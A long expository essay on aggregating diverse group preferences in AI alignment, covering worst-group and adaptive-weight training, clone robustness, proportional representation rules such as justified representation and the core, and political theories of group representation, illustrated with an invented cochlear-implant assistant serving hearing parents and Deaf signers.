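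The method needs to know each user's groups during both training and use, so it doesn't help when membership is contested. It also suits matters of personal taste, such as coffee, better than advice about cochlear implants. The assistant could give signers one answer and hearing parents another, and every user might be satisfied with their own. But the signers' claim is about what the assistant tells hearing parents, and the answer signers receive doesn't change that.

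### Training for the worst-served group

In 2024, Chakraborty and colleagues turned the rule of helping the worst-off group into a training method. The developers choose the number of groups, and the program starts with one reward model for each. It assigns every rater to the group whose reward model best predicts that rater's choices, retrains each reward model on the comparisons made by its group's raters, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. Then, in each round of training the language model, the program finds the group whose reward is currently lowest and adjusts the language model to raise it. Nobody has to name the groups, but the method places each rater in exactly one.

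In a small test with the language model GPT-2, 80 per cent of the simulated preferences favoured positive film reviews and 20 per cent favoured short ones. Ordinary training produced positive but long reviews, while worst-group training produced reviews that were both positive and short. This case is easy because one review can satisfy both groups. The dispute over X and Y is harder because the assistant cannot lead with a referral and also treat the two options equally.

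A larger test used GPT-4 to simulate two types of user. When the types were equally common, a single reward model predicted 70 per cent of one type's choices. When that type was outnumbered ten to one, accuracy fell to 42 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. By the minority's standards, the language model trained on the unbalanced data beat its untrained version in 45 per cent of comparisons, while the worst-group version won 60 per cent. However, the worst-group version seems to have learned from equal numbers of each type, so the fairer comparison is with ordinary training on equal numbers, which won 52 per cent. With only 50 test prompts, that eight-point gap could be due to chance.

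In *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) train the language model directly on comparisons, without a reward model, and include the rater's group in the prompt. Each group has a weight, and the worse the model predicts the group's choices, the more the program raises that weight. Training therefore gradually concentrates on the groups with the largest accumulated errors.

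Ramesh and colleagues compared this adaptive method with weighting each comparison by the inverse of its group's size, which gives every group equal total weight. In simulations, inverse weighting corrected for differences in the amount of data but not for differences in how hard each group's preferences were to learn, and the adaptive method did better. They also trained Gemma 2B, a small language model, on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. The adaptive method reduced the error for the worst-served country and narrowed the gap between countries. They acknowledge that it helps little when groups have similar amounts of data and their preferences are similarly hard to learn, and that focusing on the worst-served group can reduce average performance.

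A group can have a large prediction error without being badly served, because its members may simply disagree. Suppose implant users are split evenly between X and Y. The best possible prediction is 50 per cent, which gives an average error of 0.69 on the logarithmic scale used in training. Signers prefer X by 90 to 10, but the model predicts 60 to 40, which gives an error of 0.55. The program would give priority to the implant users, whose predictions can't be improved, and neglect the signers, whose preferences the model has misjudged. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) proves a related result for the method of Chakraborty and colleagues. Under the paper's assumptions, the group with the lowest reward is the one whose preferences are spread most evenly across the possible answers. Such a group is divided or indifferent, and may not be disadvantaged.

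Mukherjee and colleagues also found that worst-group training works poorly for small minorities. When they repeated the film-review test with different minority shares, the minority needed about 20 per cent of the data to approach parity with the majority. Small groups get unreliable reward models because each model learns only from its own group. The researchers' alternative learns a set of common traits from everyone's comparisons and uses each group's data only to estimate how much that group values each trait. Its win rate was up to 20 per cent higher than the older method's. The improvement depends on groups caring about the same traits. If signers care about something that hardly matters to anyone else, such as the survival of a signing school, a small set of common traits may leave it out.

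Later methods compromise between the average and the minimum. *Projection Optimization* (2025) shows that the worst-group rule is the limiting case of a family of aggregation rules. For example, in a formula from earlier work by Park and colleagues, one number controls how much low scores matter. For two groups with scores of 8 and 2, the average is 5 and the minimum is 2. Setting the number to −0.1 gives a combined score of 4.6, and setting it to −1 gives 2.7. *MPO* (2025) shows that the worst-group rule has the same objective as a weighted sum whose weights are chosen to make the sum as low as possible. A developer who adopts the worst-group rule therefore still uses weights, but lets the training procedure choose them.

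*APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) keeps every group in the calculation but gives more weight to groups with low rewards. The program tracks a running average of each group's reward on a scale from 0 to 1. If two groups have averages of 0.8 and 0.7, their weights are 27 and 73 per cent, so a small gap in reward produces a large gap in weight. When rewards are almost equal, the program uses a plain average.

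Srewa and colleagues tested adaptive weights on opinion surveys with three models of up to 3 billion parameters. The worst-served group's score was up to 28 per cent higher than with plain averaging, and the average across groups was usually higher than with the worst-group rule. One exception was the smallest model on American survey data, which averaged 0.823 with the worst-group rule and 0.780 with adaptive weights. The targets were another model's predictions of how each group would answer, so errors in those predictions would carry over into the results. An earlier comparison, *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), also found adaptive weights the fairest option, but it acknowledges that its survey data may make agreement between groups unusually easy.

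The American groups in *APPA* overlap. They include Protestants, conservatives, men, people earning over $100,000, Southerners, White people and Republicans. One man can belong to all seven, so his opinions can count in seven groups that the program treats as separate. A Black woman in Boston who is secular, liberal, a Democrat and on a modest income belongs to none of the seven. Improving the worst-served group's score therefore doesn't show that the worst-served people are better off.

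### Finer groups and the worst-off person

Chakraborty and colleagues justify their method by the egalitarian rule that society should maximise the welfare of its worst-off individual. Their objective applies this rule to group averages, and a group's average can be high even when some of its members do badly. How close the method comes to the egalitarian rule therefore depends on how finely the developers divide the population.

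The lowest group average equals the population average when everyone is in one group, and the welfare of the worst-off person when each person is a separate group. Dividing a group cannot raise the minimum, because at least one part must have an average at or below that of the whole group. It can also change which answer is selected, as in this invented example with two parents and two signers.

| | Welfare under X | Welfare under Y |
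|---|---|---|
| Parent 1 | 6 | 9 |
| Parent 2 | 6 | 9 |
| Signer without an implant | 7 | 3 |
| Signer with an implant | 1 | 3 |
| Lowest average, one group | 5 | 6 |
| Lowest average, parents and signers | 4 | 3 |
| Lowest average, four individuals | 1 | 3 |

As one group, the four people are better off with Y. If the developers separate parents from signers, worst-group training selects X, because Y is worse for the signers. If they treat each person as a separate group, it selects Y again, because X is very bad for the signer with an implant. A developer can't say that worst-group training favours X without specifying the groups.

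Splitting a group into identical halves changes the result under equal weights but not under the worst-group rule, since each half has the same average as the original group. The split also changes APPA's weights. If the group with the reward of 0.7 splits this way, its two halves together get 84 per cent of the weight instead of 73.

Dividing people into smaller groups also makes the minimum harder to measure, because small groups give unreliable estimates and the lowest of many estimates is likely to be too low by chance. A developer who treated every rater as a separate group to follow the egalitarian rule would mostly be responding to noise.

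### Redrawing groups on purpose

Because boundaries and weights affect the result, someone who wants a particular answer can choose the ones that produce it. Baum describes how people can manipulate the decisions about standing, measurement and aggregation. His example for aggregation is gerrymandering, in which politicians draw electoral districts to favour their own side. He also points out that designers could pick whichever ethically defensible option gives the outcome they want. Outsiders would find this manipulation hard to prove because each option is defensible on its own.

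Suppose 40 per cent of hearing parents prefer X to Y, along with 80 per cent of signers, 45 per cent of implant users and 45 per cent of people deafened as adults. If the four groups have equal weight, X wins with 52.5 per cent. A developer who prefers Y could combine the last three groups, which are the same size, into "deaf adults", 56.7 per cent of whom prefer X. With two equally weighted groups, average support for X falls to 48.3 per cent, and Y wins. Either list of groups would look reasonable in a published report.

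Even when all the groups are the same size, developers can change the result by how they draw them if each group casts one vote for whatever its majority prefers. If four of nine people prefer X and five prefer Y, the developers could put two X supporters and one Y supporter in each of two groups, and the remaining three Y supporters in a third. X then wins by two groups to one. Adding up everyone's individual votes would give Y a majority however the groups were drawn, because it also counts the votes of the minority within each group.

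Groups can also manipulate a system from outside. When every group has equal weight, an organisation can gain influence by splitting in two and asking for recognition of both halves. Adaptive weights let a group gain influence by complaining that the system serves it badly. In APPA, for example, each group's data stays on its own computers, and the central server receives only the rewards that the group reports. If one group has an average reward of 0.8, another can raise its weight from 73 to 95 per cent by reporting 0.5 instead of its true 0.7.

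Baum argues that society's combined values can't determine which manipulations are acceptable, because the manipulations change what those combined values are. Designers need a separate ethical standard. As with membership rules, they can choose the groups and weights before collecting any preferences. This doesn't help much if they can guess the preferences, as they easily could for hearing parents and signers. They could also publish the result for every list of groups they seriously considered, so that readers can see whether the choice of groups determined the result.

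### Duplicate answers and duplicate groups

Voting theorists have studied a similar problem with options rather than groups. In 1987, Nicolaus Tideman introduced independence of clones, a condition that a voting rule meets if adding a near-copy of one option doesn't change the outcome. Borda count fails this condition, and *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proves that the standard training of reward models does too.

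Suppose Y beats X in 55 per cent of comparisons. Against answer Z, which leaves out implants, X wins 78 per cent and Y wins 70 per cent. X averages 61.5 per cent and Y averages 62.5, so Y scores higher. If someone then adds a copy of Z with a few words changed, X's average rises to 67 and Y's to 65, so X scores higher. The copy gives the developers no new information, but the result changes because X's larger margin over Z now counts twice.

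Procaccia and colleagues correct this by giving less weight to answers that closely resemble others. If Z and its copy each count half, the averages return to 61.5 and 62.5. They tested the method on answers to a single prompt, with language models as raters, and found that adding near-copies changed the standard reward model significantly more than theirs. The test is small, but they also prove that the method withstands near-copies.

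The method does not protect against duplicate groups. It assumes that raters come at random from a fixed population, and the training procedure receives no information about who they are. Suppose the developers have 900 parents who prefer Y and 100 signers who prefer X, and then recruit another 900 parents with the same views. Support for X falls from 10 per cent to about 5. The wording of the answers hasn't changed, so their weights don't change, and the procedure treats the new percentages as an accurate record of what people want.

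Extending the idea by reducing the weight of groups with similar preferences would penalise people for agreeing. If signers in Britain and signers in France both favour X, each person still has a claim to be counted, unlike a copy of an answer. Shared membership is better evidence of duplication than shared opinion. If nearly everyone on a list of signers is also on a list of Deaf association members, developers have probably counted the same people twice, and they can check this by comparing names.

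## Protecting groups that nobody named in advance

Every weighting scheme needs groups, and whoever defines them can change the result. Some researchers avoid listing groups by looking only at which options people approve. Their methods come from the theory of committee elections, in which voters fill several seats at once. The same methods can be used whenever people choose several options, such as principles for an AI assistant or comments to show at the top of a discussion page.

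### Justified representation and the core

Suppose n people choose k options, and each person approves as many options as they like. If influence is proportional to numbers, a group of n/k people deserves one option. In 2017, Haris Aziz and colleagues used this idea to define a condition called justified representation. It protects any group of at least n/k people who all approve at least one option in common, whether or not anyone has named the group. At least one member of every such group must approve at least one of the chosen options.

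In this invented example, 12 people choose three principles for the implant assistant, so n/k is 4. Eight people approve principles a, b and c, which require the assistant to state the best age for an implant, give success rates and explain how to get a referral. The other four approve only d, which requires it to cover sign language in every answer. Picking the three most approved principles would give a, b and c, leaving those four with no principle they approve. Because they are a cohesive group of the required size, justified representation requires d. The developers could choose a, b and d. They don't need to know whether the four are Deaf, because the condition would equally protect four hearing parents.

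The guarantee lapses if one of the four withdraws approval of d, because only three supporters remain. It also lapses if all four approve d but one of them approves a as well, because that person then has an approved option, even though the other three may have none.

Extended justified representation guarantees larger groups more representation. For any whole number m, if at least m × n/k people all approve the same m options, at least one of them must approve at least m of the chosen options. Suppose the list also contains a principle e that nobody approves. Justified representation would allow a, d and e to be chosen, but the extended form would not. Here n/k is four, and the eight people agree on at least two options, so at least one of them must approve two or more of the chosen options.

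Core stability also protects people who don't all agree on a common option. A group is entitled to one option for every n/k members. A chosen set is core-stable if no group is entitled to enough options to form another set in which every member approves more options than in the chosen one. Suppose 12 people are choosing three options, so every four people are entitled to one. Four people approve a, b and c, three approve only f, three approve only g, and two approve a, f and g. Choosing a, b and c satisfies the extended form, because any four of the five people who approve f include someone who also approves a, and the same is true of g. But the eight people who approve f or g are entitled to two options, and all of them would do better with f and g. The set a, b and c is therefore not core-stable, while a, f and g is.

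Lackner and Skowron (2022), in *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences*, illustrate why such conditions are useful with a three-seat election in which 66 of 100 voters approve candidates a, b and c, 33 approve d, and one approves e. Choosing a, b and c leaves 34 voters without a candidate they approve. Choosing a, d and e gives every voter an approved candidate, but gives a single voter a third of the seats. Choosing a, b and d gives each camp seats roughly in proportion to its size. They regard all three committees as sensible, so a developer needs a stated principle to choose between them.

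### Whether a core-stable set always exists

It is always possible to choose options that satisfy justified representation and its extended form. For years nobody knew whether the same was true of the core. In December 2025, Berker, Tewolde and colleagues still called this a major open problem in *On the Edge of Core (Non-)Emptiness*. The best result at the time covered choices of up to eight options.

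*Existence of the Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections* (Becker, Greger and Peters, 2026) proved that a core-stable set always exists. The proof uses imaginary payments. Each person has a budget of 1, pays part of it to chosen options they approve, and keeps a reserve at least as large as their biggest payment. No chosen option may receive more than n/k in total, and the supporters of each rejected option must together hold less than n/k in reserve.

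In the first example, payments of this kind exist for a, b and d. Each of the eight people pays a third to a, pays a third to b and keeps a third. Each of the other four pays half to d and keeps half. The supporters of c, the only rejected option, have about 2.7 left between them, which is below 4. If the developers choose a, b and c instead, the supporters of d have nothing to pay for and keep exactly 4, so the set fails.

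Such payments guarantee core stability. To see why, suppose every member of some group prefers another set. Let each member pay their reserve to every new option they approve and their original payment to every approved option that stays. Each member approves more options in the new set than in the original, and their reserve is at least as large as any of their original payments, so each pays at least 1 in total. But no option in the new set receives more than n/k, and each new option receives less than that. The group therefore has fewer than n/k members per option in the set, which is too few to claim it.

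Becker and colleagues show that suitable payments always exist for some set, and that a computer can find such a set in reasonable time. Their paper is a preprint, but the proof-checking program Lean has verified the main theorem. They report that the AI model GPT-6 Astra found both the voting rule and the proof during a long interactive session. *Exact Sizewise Least Cores for Candidate-Disjoint Approval Chains* (October 2026) still describes the general question as open, which seems out of date. *Core Up-To-One for Participatory Budgeting with Additive Utilities* (2026) uses a similar argument to prove a relaxed guarantee for options that differ in cost.

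### Writing the options with a language model

Voting theory usually assumes a fixed list of options. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) treats every statement that someone could write as an option. People describe their opinions in their own words, and the aim is to find a short list of statements that represents those people. A language model predicts how highly each person would rate a statement and writes new statements that a given set of people should rate highly.

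With 100 people and five statements, the program looks for the statement that a group of 20 people would all rate as highly as possible. It adds this statement to the list, sets those 20 people aside and searches again among the other 80. Fish and colleagues proved that with a perfect language model the list would satisfy balanced justified representation. Under this condition, each statement is assigned an equal number of people, and no group of 20 would all give another statement at least a certain rating but all rate their assigned statements below that.

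The researchers tested the method on abortion policy in August 2024. One sample of 100 Americans supplied the opinions, and a second sample of 100 rated the statements. The researchers then assigned 20 raters to each statement to maximize the average rating. 84 raters said that their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". When GPT-4o wrote five statements directly from the same opinions, the figure was 78. Most of the success may therefore come from the language model and the favourable assignment rather than the voting procedure.

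The pilot also shows how the method can miss a small group. Five people gave the top rating to a statement calling for a ban on abortion in all cases, which came from GPT-4o's simpler list and wasn't on the main one. They rated their assigned statement lower. A group needed 20 members to have a claim, so leaving these five without their preferred statement didn't violate the condition.

Real language models make mistakes, which weakens the guarantee. GPT-4o's predictions of people's ratings were off by 0.93 points on average on a seven-point scale. For important decisions, Fish and colleagues suggest that participants also vote on one another's statements, and that organisers reject the generated list if any of those statements reveals a violation of the guarantee.

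In *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, a sequel to *Generative Social Choice*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) limit the total number of words instead of the number of statements. They also prove how much the guarantee weakens as the model's errors grow. In their example, nine out of ten people hold one opinion and the other person holds the opposite. Justified representation allows a list that gives both opinions equal space, which they consider potentially very misleading. Their stricter condition gives the majority opinion nine tenths of the words.

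This condition would count against answer X if only one stakeholder in ten wanted the assistant to cover sign language. Giving each view space in proportion to its support is a poor standard for the assistant's advice, because parents choosing a treatment need to hear about a serious option even if few people favour it. The standard does suit a summary of public opinion, which should reflect how common each view is.

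Boehmer and colleagues tested their program on three sets of drug reviews and on comments by 41 people about improving the city of Bowling Green, Kentucky. For the city comments, 5 per cent of the alternative statements they checked revealed a violation, compared with 13 per cent when GPT-4o wrote the list in one step. However, the ratings of the results came from GPT-4o rather than from participants. Its instructions for rating differed from those used to produce the lists, and the ratings from the two sets of instructions agreed only weakly.

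### Ranking comments

Revel, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere*, applied justified representation to online comments. Their data came from two sessions about campus protests, each with around 300 participants, on Remesh, a platform where people answer questions in their own words and vote on each other's answers. For each of ten questions, the researchers selected the eight comments with the highest scores, then selected eight that had to satisfy justified representation. They repeated this with three different scores.

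| Score used to select comments | Questions where the top eight already met the condition | People with no approved comment, without the requirement | With the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of approvals | 3 of 10 | 18% | 5% |
| Lowest approval rate among left, centre and right | 5 of 10 | 15% | 4% |
| Software rating of qualities such as respect and reasoning | 10 of 10 | 4% | 2% |

These results partly address the complaint that justified representation requires only one satisfied member per group, because many other people also gained an approved comment. Total scores were only slightly higher without the requirement, by 5, 6 and 18 per cent respectively. However, participants had voted on only a small share of the comments and Remesh's software predicted the remaining votes, so the improvement may be smaller with real votes.

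Revel and colleagues see two advantages over methods that use demographic labels. A platform doesn't have to guess or record anyone's identity, which avoids privacy and legal problems. The relevant groups also change with the subject, so people grouped together on a city budget can be in different groups on a basketball game. For the implant assistant, signers and hearing parents could count as one group on early language and as opponents on referral.

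### Groups found in the data

Polis is a consultation platform that Collective Constitutional AI later used to gather principles for a chatbot. Participants vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements that other people have submitted. The program places people with similar votes near each other on a map and divides the map into a few clusters. Each person belongs to one cluster, and nobody has to declare an identity.

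Polis gives each statement a group-informed consensus score by multiplying the clusters' agreement rates. Suppose one cluster has 80 people and another has 20. If 95 per cent of the first and 20 per cent of the second agree with a statement, 80 per cent of all participants agree, but the score is only 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19. A statement with agreement rates of 70 and 60 per cent has less support overall, at 68 per cent, but scores 0.42. A small cluster can therefore lower the score of a statement that it strongly rejects. Polis also moves each rate slightly towards 50 per cent, which matters most when few people in a cluster have voted.

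The score depends on how many clusters the program finds. A third statement with agreement rates of 50 and 80 per cent scores 0.40, just below the 0.42 of the statement with rates of 70 and 60 per cent. If the smaller cluster splits into two identical halves, its rate counts twice. The third statement then scores 0.32 and moves ahead of the other, which falls to about 0.25. Splitting causes the same problem when named groups have equal weight, but here a clustering program draws the boundary. The clusters also depend on which statements people submitted. If most statements concern school funding, signers could end up in the same cluster as hearing parents who disagree with them about implants.

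Revel and colleagues point out that rewarding agreement across groups can favour moderate comments and leave out people with stronger views, so a high consensus score does not guarantee representation. They imagine a forum for fans of two rival basketball teams, where the only posts popular with both sides are about someone who used to play for both. Justified representation is better than Polis's score for making sure that a list includes what different people want, though Polis's score is better for finding common ground.

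A program can also learn groups from data by sorting raters into types according to which reward model best predicts their choices, as in the worst-group method of Chakraborty and colleagues. Researchers call these latent preference groups, because no one has labelled them. Wu and Bodhwani warn that a type that predicts choices well need not correspond to a stable value or a community. For example, the program could separate raters who like short answers from raters who like long ones. This might improve its predictions a great deal, but each type would include both signers and hearing parents, and neither type would have a shared view of deafness.

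Wu and Bodhwani suggest several checks before anyone treats a type as a group of people. The type should reappear when researchers resample the data, help predict answers to new questions, and predict more than simple descriptions or a few earlier answers would. If researchers name a type, such as "supporters of sign language", they should ask people whether the name fits. These checks can show that a pattern is real and that its name describes it, but not that the people in it regard themselves as a community or accept anyone as speaking for them.

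### Fairness across thousands of subgroups

Michael Kearns, Seth Neel, Aaron Roth and Zhiwei Steven Wu proposed a middle course in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2018), in which developers list characteristics but don't choose which combinations of them matter. The paper's example is a system that accepts only Black men and white women, and so rejects every Black woman and every white man. If the four combinations of race and gender are equally common, the system accepts half of each race and half of each gender, so checking race and gender separately would reveal no disparity.

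One method protects every subgroup that a simple rule can define using the listed characteristics. With ten yes-or-no characteristics, a rule can require "yes", require "no" or ignore each one, which gives 59,049 possible subgroups. Checking every subgroup becomes impractical as characteristics are added, so one program searches for the subgroup with the worst violation, another adjusts the system to reduce it, and the two repeat these steps. The search is computationally hard in the worst case, so the practical version relies on methods that usually work but can miss a violation.

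This method is useful when people dispute who belongs to a group. The developers of the implant assistant could record both whether a person identifies as Deaf and whether other signers recognise them as Deaf. They could then check for false information in replies to people who meet at least one criterion, both, or only one, without deciding which criterion is correct. But someone still has to choose the characteristics, and the method can't protect a group that none of them describes.

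It also gives small subgroups little protection, because it multiplies the size of each gap by the subgroup's share of the population. A gap of 30 percentage points for 1 per cent of people counts as 0.3 points, while a gap of 2 points for 20 per cent counts as 0.4. This weighting makes statistical sense because large gaps in tiny samples are often due to chance, but a real harm to a few signers could go unnoticed. The method equalises a system's errors or decisions across subgroups, but it doesn't combine people's preferences about what the system should do.

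### What remains of the membership problem

With methods that use only approvals, developers don't have to decide who is Deaf, but they still have to decide who is a stakeholder. If eight more parents who approve a, b and c join the first example, n/k rises from 4 to about 6.7, and the four supporters of d are too few to keep their guarantee. Revel and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't clear whether a platform should count all its users or only those who saw a post. Recruitment can also depend on named groups. Fish and colleagues named no groups when they chose statements, but they selected participants to match the American population by gender and by vote in the 2020 election.

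Defenders can reply that every method needs a population, and that theirs needs no further boundaries inside it. This is an advantage because nobody gains by falsely claiming to be a signer if the method ignores that label, although a campaign can still bring its supporters into the population. But developers may need labels to check the result. Revel and colleagues needed participants' stated politics to report that their requirement usually helped left-wing, centrist and right-wing participants.

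The rule also depends on which options are listed. If nobody had proposed d, its four supporters would have had nothing to approve and no claim under the rule. Wu and Bodhwani similarly note that training cannot recover options that people never had a chance to choose. The best reply is to generate statements, which can add a missing option later, but only if the model produces it. Approval votes also omit information about the listed options because, as Lackner and Skowron note, a voter who is neutral about an option casts the same vote as one who opposes it. A signer who finds principle c unnecessary would therefore look the same as one who finds it insulting.

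These methods also take no account of history or power, so four people count as four people whether or not schools once stopped them from signing. There are sound reasons for this neutrality. It keeps developers from favouring groups they like, and giving signers extra weight would bring back the question of who is a signer. But counting everyone equally is still a moral choice. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) observes that explicit tools such as justified representation "enforce a certain account of representation".

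Small groups can fall below the threshold. If 900 hearing parents and 100 signers choose five principles, a group needs 200 members to have a claim, so the signers have none on their own. Defenders can reasonably reply that signers can join with parents who want the same principle, because a cohesive group doesn't need a common identity. They can also point out that the developers could raise the number of principles to ten, which would lower the threshold to 100. But if the signers have no allies, all 100 would then have to approve the same principle, and longer lists are harder for people to read and for an assistant to follow.

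Divided groups face the same obstacle. If the four supporters of d split evenly between two wordings of it, neither wording has enough support. A language model might write a version that both halves accept. In tests by Fish and colleagues on random groups of four, GPT-4o's predictions of participants' ratings implied that they would prefer a generated statement to one by another member 74.5 per cent of the time. Better wording won't help if the two halves disagree about substance, such as whether the assistant should ever recommend an implant.

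The guarantees are weakest when developers need a single answer. If k is 1, n/k is the whole population, so justified representation applies only when everyone approves the same option. Many decisions involve several choices. An answer can mention several treatments, and an assistant can follow ten principles. Developers could also build separate systems for dissatisfied groups, a use of the core that Berker and colleagues attribute to Conitzer's team. But a single assistant still has to put something first when a parent asks about implants. If even one stakeholder disapproves of X, these rules don't protect signers who object to leading with a referral.

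## Objections to group representation in political theory

The developers of the implant assistant could name signing Deaf people as a group and give them places on a panel that drafts and reviews the assistant's answers. Political theorists call this group representation and have long debated its use in legislatures. Most of their arguments also apply to such a panel, although it has much less power than a parliament.

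Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967) distinguishes standing for people from acting for them. A representative stands for people by resembling or symbolising them, and acts for them by promoting their interests. A Deaf signer on a panel stands for other signers by being one, while a hearing lawyer who saves a signing school from closure acts for Deaf signers without resembling them. Pitkin doubted that resemblance was worth much by itself, because who someone is doesn't determine what they will do.

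In descriptive representation, people stand for a group by sharing its characteristics or experience. Mansbridge (1999), in *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?*, emphasises shared experience. For example, a legislator who used to farm is to that extent a descriptive representative of farmers. Defenders of descriptive representation have to show that such people are also more likely to act for the group, or that their presence has some other benefit.

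### The case for representing groups

In *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990), Iris Marion Young proposed that oppressed groups should have public money to organise, a right to make proposals that decision-makers must answer, and a veto over policies that affect them directly. Anne Phillips, in *The Politics of Presence* (1995), and Melissa Williams, in *Voice, Trust, and Memory* (1998), argued that disadvantaged groups should be present in legislatures. Mansbridge asked when the benefits of that presence outweigh its drawbacks. Together they give three main reasons for group representation.

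One argument for group representation is that majorities overlook experience they lack. Mansbridge mentions the design of surgical instruments, where left-handed people have a perspective that right-handed designers may miss. Similarly, hearing developers might let an AI assistant report how many children with cochlear implants "develop language" when the study behind the figure measured only speech. A signer would probably notice sooner that the study left out sign language.

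Past exclusion also breeds mistrust. In 1970, campaigners for an Equal Rights Amendment to the US Constitution were working with a sympathetic senator, Birch Bayh, but rejected his proposed wording, based on an existing amendment, as too weak. They already distrusted him, and a young man on his staff had reportedly called them "hysterical". Mansbridge thinks Bayh's wording would have removed an uncertainty that later helped to defeat the amendment, and that the campaigners might have accepted it from a woman senator, though nobody can test this. The survey evidence she cites is mixed. Claudine Gay found that Black Americans were more likely to contact their representative in Congress if the representative was Black, but Elizabeth Haynes repeated the study for women and found no such effect. Developers therefore need to check for mistrust group by group. The Milan congress and its effect on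 schools give signing Deaf people an obvious reason for mistrust.

The remaining reason concerns interests that nobody has yet articulated, which Mansbridge calls "uncrystallized". Voters can't instruct a representative on a question that hasn't come up. In 1993 Carol Moseley-Braun, then the only Black member of the US Senate, objected to an amendment renewing the patent on a design that featured the Confederate flag. The issue hadn't been on the political agenda, and the amendment would have passed unnoticed without her. She persuaded enough senators to change their minds. A panel for the implant assistant would also face unforeseen questions, such as what to tell a parent who asks about a new gene therapy.

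To get from these reasons to places for a group, one needs several premises:

- Missing knowledge: because of inexperience, mistrust and unarticulated interests, a body without members of a disadvantaged group lacks knowledge that it needs.
- Common ground: the members have enough in common that some of them can supply this knowledge for the rest.
- Existence: the people in the category form a group that someone can represent.
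- Benefit: a place for the group helps its members and doesn't distort the group.
- Voice: the people who get the places will speak for the other members.
- Entitlement: disadvantage gives the group a claim to places, in addition to each member's claim to count as an individual.

Even if all six are true, they support giving a group places in a discussion much better than they support giving it extra weight in a count. Mansbridge points out that a right-handed politician who fears losing left-handed voters will vote as they wish, so counting interests doesn't require a left-handed politician. But someone without the experience of being left-handed will find it harder to contribute to an open-ended discussion. By this reasoning, the developers need signers on the panel that drafts answers, but they don't yet have a reason to give signers more than their share of the weight in training.

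### Members with different interests

Mansbridge considers the greatest drawback of choosing representatives by group to be essentialism, the assumption that all members of a group share an identity that no outsider has. Critics believe the common-ground premise depends on this assumption. Elizabeth Spelman argued in *Inessential Woman* (1988) that feminists who wrote about "women" had mostly described white middle-class women. A Black woman's experience of being a woman isn't a separate part of her life that matches a white woman's, so the supposed common experience was that of the group's most powerful members.

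Kimberlé Crenshaw, who introduced the term "intersectionality" in 1989, showed how people who belong to two disadvantaged groups can lose the protection meant for each. General Motors hired no Black women before 1964. When it later laid off its newest workers first, the Black women lost their jobs, and five of them sued. The court found no sex discrimination, because the company had hired white women before 1964, and it would not let the five women combine race and sex discrimination in one claim.

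The same thing can happen on a panel. Mansbridge describes an Illinois commission on the status of women that proposed a law requiring men accused of rape to show that the woman had consented. Only one of the 16 members was a Black woman. Mansbridge says it isn't clear whether the commission discussed why such a law might trouble Black women, given the history of lynching and racist policing. A panel for the implant assistant could include a signer without an implant and an implant user who doesn't sign, and still have nobody who knows how other signers treat a signer with an implant.

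Young replied that people can share a social position without sharing an identity or an opinion. *Gender as Seriality* uses Jean-Paul Sartre's distinction between a group, whose members recognise one another and pursue something together, and a series, whose members are merely in a similar situation. Strangers waiting for a bus are a series. They may disagree about everything, but they will all be late if it doesn't come. Similarly, a hospital without interpreters causes trouble for every signer in the area, whatever they think of cochlear implants. In *Inclusion and Democracy* (2000), Young added that people in a similar position share a perspective, meaning the experience and questions they start from, but may reach different conclusions.

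Nielsen concludes that Young relocates the problem of essentialism instead of solving it. The objection has some force, because saying who belongs to the series requires saying which conditions place people in it, and not everyone will have faced all of them. A signer who went to a signing school and a signer who met no other deaf people until adulthood have had very different lives. Young's reply is still good enough to give developers a reason to include signers, but not to let them infer from the label what signers want. The variation that researchers have measured within groups is a further reason not to make that inference.

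The practical response is to have several speakers for each group. One person could in theory supply a missing perspective, but Mansbridge gives four reasons why one is rarely enough. Several members can work out new ideas together. They are more willing to voice a minority view, and better able to convince others that it is widely held within their group. They can attend different committees, where much of the work happens. Most importantly, they can disagree with one another. Her example is two Black members of Congress. William Gray didn't support the Black caucus's alternative budget, because he chaired the Budget Committee. George Crockett condemned the State Department for refusing Yasser Arafat a visa. She thinks Congress represented Black Americans far better with both men than it would have with only one.

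Developers should therefore look for signers who are likely to disagree, including some with implants, and record each person's view instead of one group position. They might also let the signers meet by themselves. *A Contingent ‘Yes’ Revisited* (Mansbridge, 2023) discusses the caucuses that Black women in Congress formed because they needed a space of their own besides the Black caucus and the women's caucus. One of these caucuses works on Black maternal health, an issue on which few politicians had taken a position.

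No panel can include every combination of characteristics. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, illustrate this with a Jorge Luis Borges story in which a group tries to set up a congress that represents everybody. One delegate could stand for cattlemen, Uruguayans, men with red beards or people sitting in armchairs, and the only adequate congress turns out to be the whole world. Critics of group representation often ask why left-handers and redheads shouldn't then have seats too. Mansbridge answers that they should have a voice whenever their perspective is relevant to the decision. Red hair is irrelevant to an answer about cochlear implants, but age at deafness, first language and experience with a device are relevant, as are combinations of these that change what happens to a person.

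### Categories and organisations

The sociologist Rogers Brubaker disputes the premise that the groups to be represented exist. In *Ethnicity without Groups* (2004), he criticises "groupism", the habit of treating ethnic groups as bounded entities that have their own interests and take part in conflicts. He argues that the real participants are mostly organisations, such as parties, militias and churches, that claim to speak for a group. People in an ethnic category may feel and act as a group at some times and hardly at all at others. In the Transylvanian city of Cluj, for example, nationalist politicians kept up a loud dispute between Romanians and Hungarians, but ethnicity seldom mattered in most residents' daily dealings.

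Brubaker warns against sentences like "The Deaf community wants sign language in every answer", which treat a category of people as if it could hold a view. The Canadian Association of the Deaf, an organisation, adopted a position paper, and individual signers can rate answers, but the Deaf community as a whole does neither. The problem is worse for people deafened late in life, many of whom may never have met another such person, let alone formed a view together.

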